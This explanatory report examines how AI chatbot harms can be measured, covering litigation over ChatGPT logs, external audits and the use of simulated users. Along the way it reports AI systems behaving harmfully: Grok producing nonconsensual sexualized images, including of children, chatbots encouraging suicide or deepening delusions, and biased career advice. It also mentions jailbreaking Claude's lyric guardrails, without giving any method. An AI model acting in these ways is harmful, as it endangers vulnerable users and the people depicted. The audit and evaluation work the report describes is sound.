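Two months before OpenAI filed those figures, the plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs at all. They accuse the company of destroying evidence, tampering with the sample and misleading the court about what it could search. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, said OpenAI had been "making misrepresentations" for two years (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

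The first complaint concerns records that could never have entered the sample. According to the plaintiffs, these include:

- Billions of consumer chats that OpenAI destroyed because users had deleted them or had turned off ChatGPT's history.
- Almost all logs from the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.
- Logs from business customers' ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI says it doesn't control.

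Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million logs from Copilot, a separate product from ChatGPT, according to the Ars Technica report *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chats, on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. OpenAI's engineer Vincent Monaco estimated the cost of retrieving and decompressing samples of 20 million and 120 million records, so compressed chats, unlike deleted ones, could still be sampled. However, the plaintiffs had wanted OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before compressing or deleting the logs, which would have produced a count from nearly all consumer chats instead of a sample.

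Their second complaint is that OpenAI changed the sample after both sides had agreed on it. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10% of the sample, or more than two million. The two groups add up to that only if the first was closer to 1.3 million. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web, a use central to their case.

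Whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order is in dispute. Citing Monaco's testimony, the plaintiffs claim that the company considered complying, decided it would be hard and took no steps to do so. But in a June 2025 proposal, OpenAI referred to logs that it "has segregated and preserved" because of the order. At a February 2026 hearing, Judge Wang said there was still an issue about how and whether OpenAI had complied.

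Third, the plaintiffs complain about redactions. OpenAI delivered the 20 million logs in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". Judge Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs say this version still hides many of their names and web domains.

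Redaction can bias a count of copied passages even when nobody removes a conversation. News articles contain many names, and a search for long identical passages may miss a copied paragraph if the redaction tool has blanked out a name in the middle. If a search found 24 copied passages and redaction had hidden an equal number, the true number would be 48.

The most serious accusation concerns OpenAI's ability to search its output logs. In a sworn statement in May 2025, Monaco said that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of these logs for specific content. But the plaintiffs say that Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal effort to study and prevent regurgitation, had already built search tools and collected more than 80 million de-identified conversations, 78 million of them by June 2023.

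OpenAI told the court that it couldn't search all its outputs for any training data, and that Giraffe's analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question. This argument has some merit, because searching 80 million prepared conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones. Monaco's broader statement that no search mechanism existed is harder to reconcile with Giraffe.

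OpenAI chose Monaco to testify on its behalf about regurgitation and Giraffe. In April 2026, Judge Wang found that he was not sufficiently prepared (*Opinion & Order re Monaco Deposition*, 2026). She ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours and postponed a decision on penalties, according to a news report quoted on Kip Currier's ethics blog.

OpenAI answered the sanctions request in August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued that the plaintiffs were presenting routine practices in a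 heavily litigated case as misconduct. OpenAI's web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* defends deletion as a matter of users' control over their private chats.

Besides excluding the sample, the plaintiffs ask the court to find, and tell the jury, that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Under the federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Such a finding would be a penalty that decides the issue for this case, not an estimate of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

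The plaintiffs still want to use the sample themselves, but only to illustrate how ChatGPT works, not to show how often it copies.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, had reported no ruling on the request by mid-October 2026, and OpenAI's own list of developments includes none through October 30.

### How much could the missing chats matter?

The interval of 0.8 to 1.8 per million covers only the luck of the draw. It describes the conversations OpenAI could still sample, which may differ from the ones people actually had. If d is the share of conversations that are missing, the true rate is

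(1 − d) × (rate in the kept chats) + d × (rate in the missing chats)

Suppose that a third of all chats are missing and that they contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would be 4.8 per million, four times the estimate and far outside the interval. A larger sample of the kept chats wouldn't correct this. With two billion of them, the interval would shrink to between 1.15 and 1.25 per million and still exclude the true rate. Readers might also trust the estimate more because it looked so precise.

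The same formula limits what the plaintiffs can claim. For regurgitation to occur in 1 conversation in 10,000 overall, the missing third would need a rate of about 300 per million, roughly 250 times the rate in the kept chats. So large a difference is hard to believe. Some users may delete chats to hide that they were avoiding a paywall, but many others delete them for unrelated reasons. The replaced conversations matter less because there were fewer of them. If two million of the replaced originals had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the estimate would roughly double, to 2.3 per million.

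OpenAI's evidence is therefore fairly strong that verbatim copying is rare across ordinary consumer chats, but weak on the exact number of copies. It is weakest for chats that drew on live web pages, if the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's replacements left too few of them. The result of the deleted-chat comparison would help, even though the comparison only counted search terms. The court could publish that result without exposing any user's words.

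### From copied text to injured people

Copying is unusually easy to find in a log, because a computer can compare each reply with the original article. There is no such original for a reply that deepens someone's delusion, so investigators have to rely on fallible graders. The damage also happens outside the conversation, to a person whose identity de-identification is meant to hide.

A random sample of separate conversations is also badly suited to detecting harm that builds up over time. Suppose OpenAI had kept 20 billion chats and investigators sampled 20 million, or 1 in 1,000. A person with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance of appearing in the sample and a 9% chance of appearing more than once. The sample could include thousands of people whose beliefs grew more dangerous over several months without showing the change in any of them. Linking each person's chats would solve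 this but intrude much further on their privacy.

People may be especially likely to delete chats about suicide, abuse or mental illness, so missing records could be a bigger problem in cases about those subjects. Heavy redaction can also remove the names, places and family details that show whether advice was dangerous for the person who received it.

Families suing over deaths have relied on chat logs. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, were the first of five families to sue OpenAI for wrongful death, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged a relative's suicide, according to a December 2025 newspaper report that Currier quotes. Their lawyers analyzed the messages in his account and shared the analysis with reporters, who could then trace how his relationship with the chatbot escalated during a mental health crisis.

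## What can auditors show from outside the company?

Most people who suspect that a chatbot harms its users will never see the company's logs. They can still audit the chatbot from outside, and five designs are common.

| Design | What auditors do | What they can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Send the same request repeatedly, changing one thing about the apparent user | That this detail changes the replies | How many real users it affects |
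| Sock puppets | Create artificial accounts or profiles that imitate kinds of users | How replies might differ between such users | Whether real users resemble the profiles |
| Field audit | Ask real users to put set questions through their own accounts | What those accounts produce for those questions | What the users would have asked by themselves |
| Donated data | Collect conversations that users have already had | What those users actually received | How common it is among people who didn't donate |
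| Sample of public outputs | Draw at random from what the system has posted publicly | The rate of harm among public outputs | What happens in private |

Donated conversations come closest to ordinary private use, because people had them for their own purposes and with their own settings. But *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) reports that large public collections usually don't record who the users are, so auditors can't use them to compare groups. Collecting such details makes donors easier to identify.

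### Changing one thing about the user

Outsiders can run the kind of test that Eloundou and colleagues ran inside OpenAI, varying only the user's name, but they have to write the requests themselves instead of taking them from logs.

Abeliuk and colleagues propose a framework for these tests, which they call Situated Interaction Auditing. They argue that most research on bias examines how a model describes or ranks other people, such as job applicants, and therefore misses how it treats the person typing. A model could judge every applicant fairly and still give worse medical advice to users who seem poor. The framework divides the signals that users give about themselves into three types:

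- Surface markers, such as names and places, from which a model may infer gender, ethnicity or class.
- Writing style and dialect, which every user has and which few bias studies have examined.
- Stated identity, such as "I am gay" or "I was diagnosed with depression".

It also has five design principles. The request must stay the same across versions, so that only the signal varies. The signals should be ones that real users give. Auditors should test signals in combination as well as alone, since a model's responses to gender and class separately may not predict how it treats a woman with an upper-class surname. The exchanges should resemble real use and, where possible, last for several turns. Finally, auditors should measure several outcomes, such as tone, content and any salary the model suggests, and choose them before seeing the results.

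Some of these principles conflict. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, so holding the wording fixed makes a test less realistic, but letting it vary makes it hard to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the request. Auditors also can't easily tell why an answer changes when a user mentions being a vice president at a consulting firm. The model may be reacting to the user's status or sensibly adapting its advice to the work.

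Abeliuk and colleagues tried out the framework with Chilean names. They wrote requests in Spanish for practical advice on nine subjects and began each with a sentence giving the user's name. To vary apparent social class, they combined first names with surnames from Chile's highest- and lowest-status groups, which gave them 118 invented users. They sent the requests to GPT-4o mini and two models from the Qwen family, at temperature zero.

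Over all nine subjects, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. The exception was advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's tone was 0.48 standard deviations more positive towards people with high-status names. If the tone scores follow a bell curve, a random reply to a high-status name would be more positive than a random reply to a low-status one about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People with low-status names got more hedging and more emphatic language, and a grader model rated their advice as slightly less helpful.

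Qwen-2.5's employment advice also differed in tone, but it was warmer for low-status names. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone, hedging or emphasis. An auditor who finds bias in one model therefore can't assume that another model is biased, or that any bias it has favors the same people.

A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Nine subjects, three models and five measures of tone and quality make 135 comparisons for social class alone, so about seven should pass the usual 5% significance test even if names have no effect. The researchers didn't correct for this across subjects and models. The differences in tone are probably real anyway, because both passed a stricter 0.1% test. If names had no effect, 135 comparisons would produce at least one result that strong only about one time in eight. The difference in helpfulness is less certain,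 because it passed only the 5% test and the grader's helpfulness scores correlated at just 0.42 with people's.

The study shows that names can change GPT-4o mini's career advice, but it can't show how many Chileans have received worse advice because of their names. Few users give their full name before asking for such advice, although a chatbot with memory may already know it.

### The same questions through 800 accounts

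A field audit uses real users' accounts instead of invented users. Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat and copied the replies into a survey.

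Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. Two were multiple-choice questions from the college medicine part of MMLU, a test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of simple moral judgments. For comparison, the researchers put the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where the model knows nothing about the user. They also tried three kinds of sock puppet by adding text to the API prompts:

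- A random conversation from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs.
- A WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question.
- An invented profile, such as that of a mayor who wants to improve public health, with a few personal details.

When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of replies through the API and 35% of replies through real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Replies to each of the nine recommendation prompts varied more through real accounts than through the API on all three of the researchers' measures of variety.

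The invented profiles tended to produce more variety than the real accounts, while the other two kinds of sock puppet produced less. Even a set of profiles that led to as many different companies as the real accounts might not lead to the same ones. Auditors who use sock puppets therefore need some field data to check them against. The same problem arises when a language model plays the user.

About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account. The dropouts can't explain the result for Tesla, because even if all of them had received replies that included Tesla, the share of replies that included it would have risen only to about 68%.

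Personalization may not explain the whole gap. ChatGPT's website also differs from the API in ways that don't depend on the user, such as its system prompt. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to keep memory on and had no comparison group with memory off, so they couldn't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of these other differences.

Participants also asked each question only once. If Tesla appears in 35% of replies, every user might have a 35% chance of seeing it, or 35% of users might always see it. Asking twice would help distinguish these cases. About 12% of users would get Tesla both times if everyone had the same chance, compared with 35% if the answer depended only on the account.

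The benchmark questions show less than the recommendations do. The researchers deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently through the API, so the results don't measure how often an account changes the answer to a typical medical question. For a broader test, they gave the models 514 MMLU questions, using ten sock puppets of each kind. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with random conversations added gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten ordinary API runs.

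Some of those new answers would have appeared in ten more API runs. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten and present in the next. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to attribute to chance, because its scores with sock puppets were consistently lower than in any of the ordinary runs.

Field audits also depend on participants following instructions. The researchers checked 50 of the chat links participants had submitted. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question. Four of the remaining 32 chats contained earlier conversation, although participants were supposed to start a new chat each time.

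OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's memory system, so the percentages describe products that have changed. The study is good evidence that API tests miss much of the variation users see, but it didn't measure harm, and more varied suggestions for films or haircuts don't hurt anyone.

### News answers, Grok images and grocery prices

Three other audits in 2025 and early 2026 reached many more readers than the field study. Their samples represent very different things.

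The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to DW, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked common questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", in 14 languages. Their journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The EBU (2025) announced that they found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

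EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". The design supports this well, because a mistranslated question or one careless reviewer can't account for problems in 14 languages. Every answer was different, but the reviewers judged them all by the same criteria, so the results are evidence of a common harm in the sense of a shared type of content.

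The 45% figure is less useful as an estimate of what ordinary users receive, because the broadcasters chose the questions instead of drawing them at random from what people ask. The average also hides large differences between products. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

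The study repeated, on a larger scale, a BBC study from February 2025 in which more than half of the answers had significant problems. That share fell to 45% in the later study, which also added new countries, languages and reviewers, so the fall doesn't prove that the assistants improved. In a fair comparison, the same broadcasters would ask the same questions again.

Outside auditors of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, were unusually able to sample what real users had requested and received, because Grok posted the images it made for them publicly on X. In January 2026, after users had prompted Grok to produce pictures of real people in bikinis without those people's consent, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to the table in The Decoder's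 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH multiplied that share by an estimated total of 4.6 million images to get about 3 million sexualized images.

The New York Times (2026) reported that CCDH also identified 101 sexualized images of children in the sample and estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images. The newspaper did its own analysis with two AI models, and people checked some of the results. Bouchaud (2025), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined another 20,000 images for the research group AI Forensics.

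| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of adults or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million over nine days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

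CCDH found 12,995 hits in a sample of 20,000, which gives a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images. The gap between its total and the newspaper's is about 1.2 million. The groups' definitions of harm and the days they covered therefore mattered far more than sampling error. The newspaper counted only women, which probably explains much of the gap. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and applying that share to CCDH's 3 million gives about 2.4 million.

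The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate is also more sensitive to grading errors. CCDH's analysis was AI-assisted, and if the grading wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. People could remove such errors by checking the 101 images.

These totals count only images that Grok posted on X, not images that users made in private. They don't show how many people Grok undressed, because one person may appear in many images. Auditors also need the platform to let them collect posts. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualized images.

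In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, set out to learn whether the grocery delivery company Instacart charged people different prices for the same items. They didn't need a representative sample to find out. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes how 437 shoppers in four cities added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time, then stopped before paying. At one Seattle store, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for some shoppers and $4.89 for others, a 23% difference, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

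The volunteers in *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) were Consumer Reports members and More Perfect Union supporters, so they don't represent Instacart's customers. But one shopper at each price is enough to show that two prices exist at the same moment. Because everyone shopped at once, neither a price change during the day nor a difference between stores could explain the result.

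Some news reports put the number of shoppers at about 200, but the claim would still hold with that lower number. Each of the five experiments would have 40 people, and even a price that only 5% of customers saw would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

The test couldn't show why a particular shopper saw the higher price. Instacart might have used personal data or assigned customers to groups at random. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the program was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. Random groups would serve that purpose.

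The annual cost is also uncertain. Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, reported that the practice could cost shoppers an extra $1,200 a year. A household would pay that much extra only if it kept getting the high prices. If Instacart assigned prices separately for each item or order, much of the difference would average out.

Instacart announced the end of the program on December 22, less than two weeks after the findings came out. Auditors could test a chatbot in a similar way by having volunteers ask the same question at the same moment. They would need several replies from each account, because two replies may differ only by chance and so don't prove unequal treatment the way two prices for the same box of crackers do.

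### The attempts that failed

An auditor who reports only the prompts that worked must also report the total number of attempts to show how often the model fails. In the Concord case, the music publishers' investigators prompted Claude themselves, and by May 2025 the publishers had given Anthropic the records of about 4,659 prompts and outputs they relied on. If all of those outputs contained lyrics, 93% of attempts produced lyrics if the investigators made 5,000 attempts, but fewer than 1% did if they made 500,000.

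Anthropic asked for the rest of the prompts and argued that each success might have required hundreds of failures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California at first refused. It considered the requests too broad and treated the unused prompts as attorney work product, which is material that lawyers prepare for a case and can usually keep from the other side.

The publishers then made clear they would argue that Claude's guardrails, its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, didn't work. In October 2025 Judge van Keulen ruled that if they presented evidence of the guardrails failing, Anthropic must in fairness be able to show how often the guardrails had held. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's joint filing, the publishers had to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the random sample of Claude's records, and how many of those did and didn't produce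 lyrics. The judge soon extended this requirement to the 15,000 records from the keyword search, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

A December ruling went further. It required the publishers to hand over all prompts and outputs, "negative as well as positive", from their investigators and witnesses in the investigation after the lawsuit began, including prompts that lawyers had drafted for them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision*, 2025). For the earlier investigation, the publishers had to provide only totals. Van Keulen wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ..." (eDiscovery Today, *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, 2026).

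The two sides disagreed about how to count outputs such as allegedly "hallucinated" lyrics, so van Keulen ordered separate counts of positive results, disputed results, cases where the guardrails worked and other harmless outputs. If 1,000 outputs included 100 positive results and 100 disputed ones, for example, the success rate would be 10% or 20%, depending on whether the disputed results counted as positive.

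Auditors' test prompts can also distort a company's logs. If 500 million records included 5,000 of the publishers' prompts, those prompts would account for 10 records per million. The two sides assumed that only 60 per million involved lyrics, so the publishers' investigators could have produced a sixth of the apparent demand for lyrics.

An investigator can get lyrics from Claude without proving that any customer received them. In 2025 the court dismissed the music publishers' claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users, though it let them try again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the court found that it wasn't enough to allege that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic says that the publishers dropped these claims the night before it filed its brief in April 2026, and that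 the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs they complained about.

### Adversarial and ordinary prompts

The publishers said their investigators had used prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen thought Anthropic should be able to ask whether ordinary users "would" submit them and whether the investigators had used tricks to get around Claude's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. Adversarial testing can show that a prompt produces an output, but not that ordinary users would submit that prompt.

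The rate of harm in ordinary use is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each w is the share of conversations in which people use a certain prompt, and each p is the chance that the prompt gets a harmful reply. Adversarial testers find prompts with a high p. They learn almost nothing about w, and without it they can't calculate the rate, however many prompts they try.

Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time, but people use it in only 1 in 10 million conversations. It adds 0.09 harmful replies per million conversations. Suppose also that one type of everyday question makes up 5% of conversations and gets a harmful reply once in 100,000 times. It adds 0.5 harmful replies per million, more than five times as many. Testers would find the jailbreak much more alarming, and after trying the everyday questions a thousand times, they would probably conclude that those questions were safe.

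A single successful adversarial prompt proves that the system can produce the harmful output, which is enough to refute a company's claim that its safeguards always work. Other people can also copy the prompt. If it spreads on social media, its share of conversations may rise a thousandfold in a week, so a rate of harmful outputs that was correct when investigators measured it can quickly become too low.

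An auditor's success also deserves less weight the harder it was to get. A plain request for a song's lyrics that works on the third try is much better evidence of what customers could receive than a success that depends on settings ordinary users can't change, like those some experts used in the OpenAI litigation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World argues that evidence of what users did may carry more weight than what an investigator obtained by extraordinary methods, and reports that a British court recognized this distinction in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

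When skilled testers try hard to make a model produce a harmful output and fail, that is some evidence that ordinary users will rarely see the same harm. This evidence is strongest for outputs that testers know how to look for, such as a particular song or a recipe for a poison, and much weaker for harms that users run into without trying. For example, a lonely user may come to believe, over months of friendly conversation, that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. A tester who spends a day attacking the chatbot's safeguards may never have that kind of conversation.

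## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Researchers cannot ethically assign a chatbot to people with delusions to find out whether it makes the delusions worse. They can study the question without putting anyone at risk by having a language model play the user. Simulation works well for comparing chatbots under identical conditions. But simulated users differ from real people in ways that change the results, and most studies of those differences concern shopping, tutoring and other everyday tasks.

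### How a simulated conversation works

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They began with personas, which describe who the user is, and gave each one a goal. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six goals, such as getting approval for a risky plan, to make 30 user profiles.

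Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. At each turn it read the user's profile and the conversation so far, then wrote the next message. The chatbot under test saw only the conversation. After at most ten exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the chatbot's behavior. Both sides vary by chance, so the researchers ran each combination three times. With nine chatbots, that made 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations.

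Some studies also give the simulated user a history, including facts to reveal only if the chatbot asks. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, did this for simulated teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the teenager pushed back, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. A real teenager can't give two different answers to the same message. (The comparison covers only conversations in which the chatbot set a limit, so it says little about chatbots that rarely do.)

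A simulated user can also respond to a reply that no real user received, which isn't possible when researchers replay logged conversations. Weilnhammer's team took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let both versions continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer for at least five more exchanges. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes others more likely, at least with these simulated users.

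Developers can do all of this before releasing a model. In principle, they can also make the simulated conversations as long as they like, but most are short. Mock and colleagues stopped at 20 exchanges. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) is unusual because it follows 15 models through 30 days of a simulated emerging psychosis.

Short tests may miss much of the danger. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time when the history included 350 more earlier messages.

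### Simulated customers are too easy to please

Two studies compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. The agent succeeds if it makes the right changes to the company's database and gives the customer the right information. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 shopping tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks.

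Two other studies looked beyond customer service. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with mathematics or writing a document. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 existing conversations on 16 subjects. In all four studies, simulated users were wordier, more polite or more forthcoming than real ones.

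| Study | Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Customer messages that are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Customer messages that are short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Dou and colleagues | Words per message to a mathematics tutor | 15.5 | 87.6 (GPT-4o, no detailed profile) |
| Liu and colleagues | Words the user writes per conversation | 150 | 659 (GPT-5.2, no detailed persona) |

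These habits make the agent's job easier. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A company relying on the simulator with the highest completion rate would have measured a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, missing about 39% of the failures. The results also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

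Simulated customers also represent some people better than others. Seshadri's team sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for those who speak African American English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was largest for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants, both at 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American English (39.4% against 50.6%), which a test with one generic simulated customer would not have revealed.

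These gaps are probably exaggerated. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as those in which the agent failed five times out of five with simulated customers, so simulated success on them was 0% by definition, compared with 30.8% with people. But a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so a second round of simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. This way of choosing tasks can't easily explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

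Better instructions can reduce the problem. Dou and colleagues gave their simulator detailed profiles of what individual users knew, what they wanted and how they wrote. They then compared ratings from simulated conversations with people's ratings of the same chatbots, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same order. With the profiles, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents.

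That is a real improvement, but the researchers extracted the profiles from actual conversations by the people being simulated. A developer whose product has no users yet can't do this. A simulator can also rank chatbots perfectly and still get their failure rates wrong, for example by underestimating every rate by half.

Adding invented detail to a persona can even make simulated users less realistic. In all three models Liu and colleagues tried, replacing a generic persona with one written for the situation, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, made what the simulated users disclosed about themselves less like what real people disclose.

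Training a model on real users' messages may work better, but the evidence is mixed. UserLM, which was trained this way, came closest to real users on most of Liu's measures, although some of the comparison conversations came from the same collection as its training data. It did badly on the customer-service tasks. Zhou's team scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behavior, results and opinions matched people's. UserLM scored 62.0, the best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

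These four studies measured task success, how users wrote and how they rated the chatbot, but not harm, and it isn't clear whether the same biases would raise or lower a measured harm rate. A simulated user who readily explains that he has stopped taking his medication makes the danger easy for the chatbot to spot, which may make the chatbot look safer than it is. Instructing simulated users to provoke failures, as Weilnhammer's study did, may make it look too dangerous. Only 62 of Liu's conversations concerned mental health, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their own findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended conversations.

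Simulations can also miss problems that nobody thought to look for. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that adapts its reports to each user. It did well in tests with synthetic users and model graders. Interviews with 21 real users revealed nine kinds of error that those tests had missed, such as overstating what the user knew. Even with examples from the interviews, the model graders couldn't predict users' satisfaction better than always guessing the most common answer would.

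### Simulated users in distress

Researchers studying delusions have rarely had real conversations to compare with their simulations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 16 cases of 12 turns each, based on themes from reported incidents. *AI Psychosis* (2026) imitated particular Reddit users by giving a model five of their old posts, because those users' chatbot conversations weren't available. People may well write differently to a chatbot than on a public forum.

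More recent studies have asked clinicians whether the simulated users are believable. One of them concerns VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users whose personas were developed with clinical guidance and vary in how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 conversations based on ten of these personas. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

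The clinicians' median rating for realism was 4 out of 5 for how the simulated users presented their problems and 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. The clinicians' judgment of a user's risk level matched the user's instructions 71.6% of the time, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended. Their judgment of openness matched only 36.5% of the time, about as often as guessing among the three levels would have.

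If simulated users don't reliably hide suicidal thoughts, the test has a serious weakness, because people who hide them are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize. A good score is then weak evidence of how the chatbot treats those people. Bentley and colleagues, who tested an early version of VERA-MH, identify this as something to improve.

Weilnhammer's simulated users did better: 27 clinicians gave 488 exchanges an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a clinician reading one exchange can judge only whether a patient might have written it. If every simulated patient is articulate and cooperative, each may be believable even though the group doesn't resemble real patients.

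The other checks provide less evidence. Twelve clinicians helped design the SAFE-Teen conversations, but Mock and colleagues chose the model to play the teenagers based on 24 ratings of ten conversations. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) had 15 simulated therapy patients fill in standard clinical questionnaires. A model instructed to be depressed will presumably report symptoms of depression, so its answers show that it followed its instructions, not that it talks like a patient.

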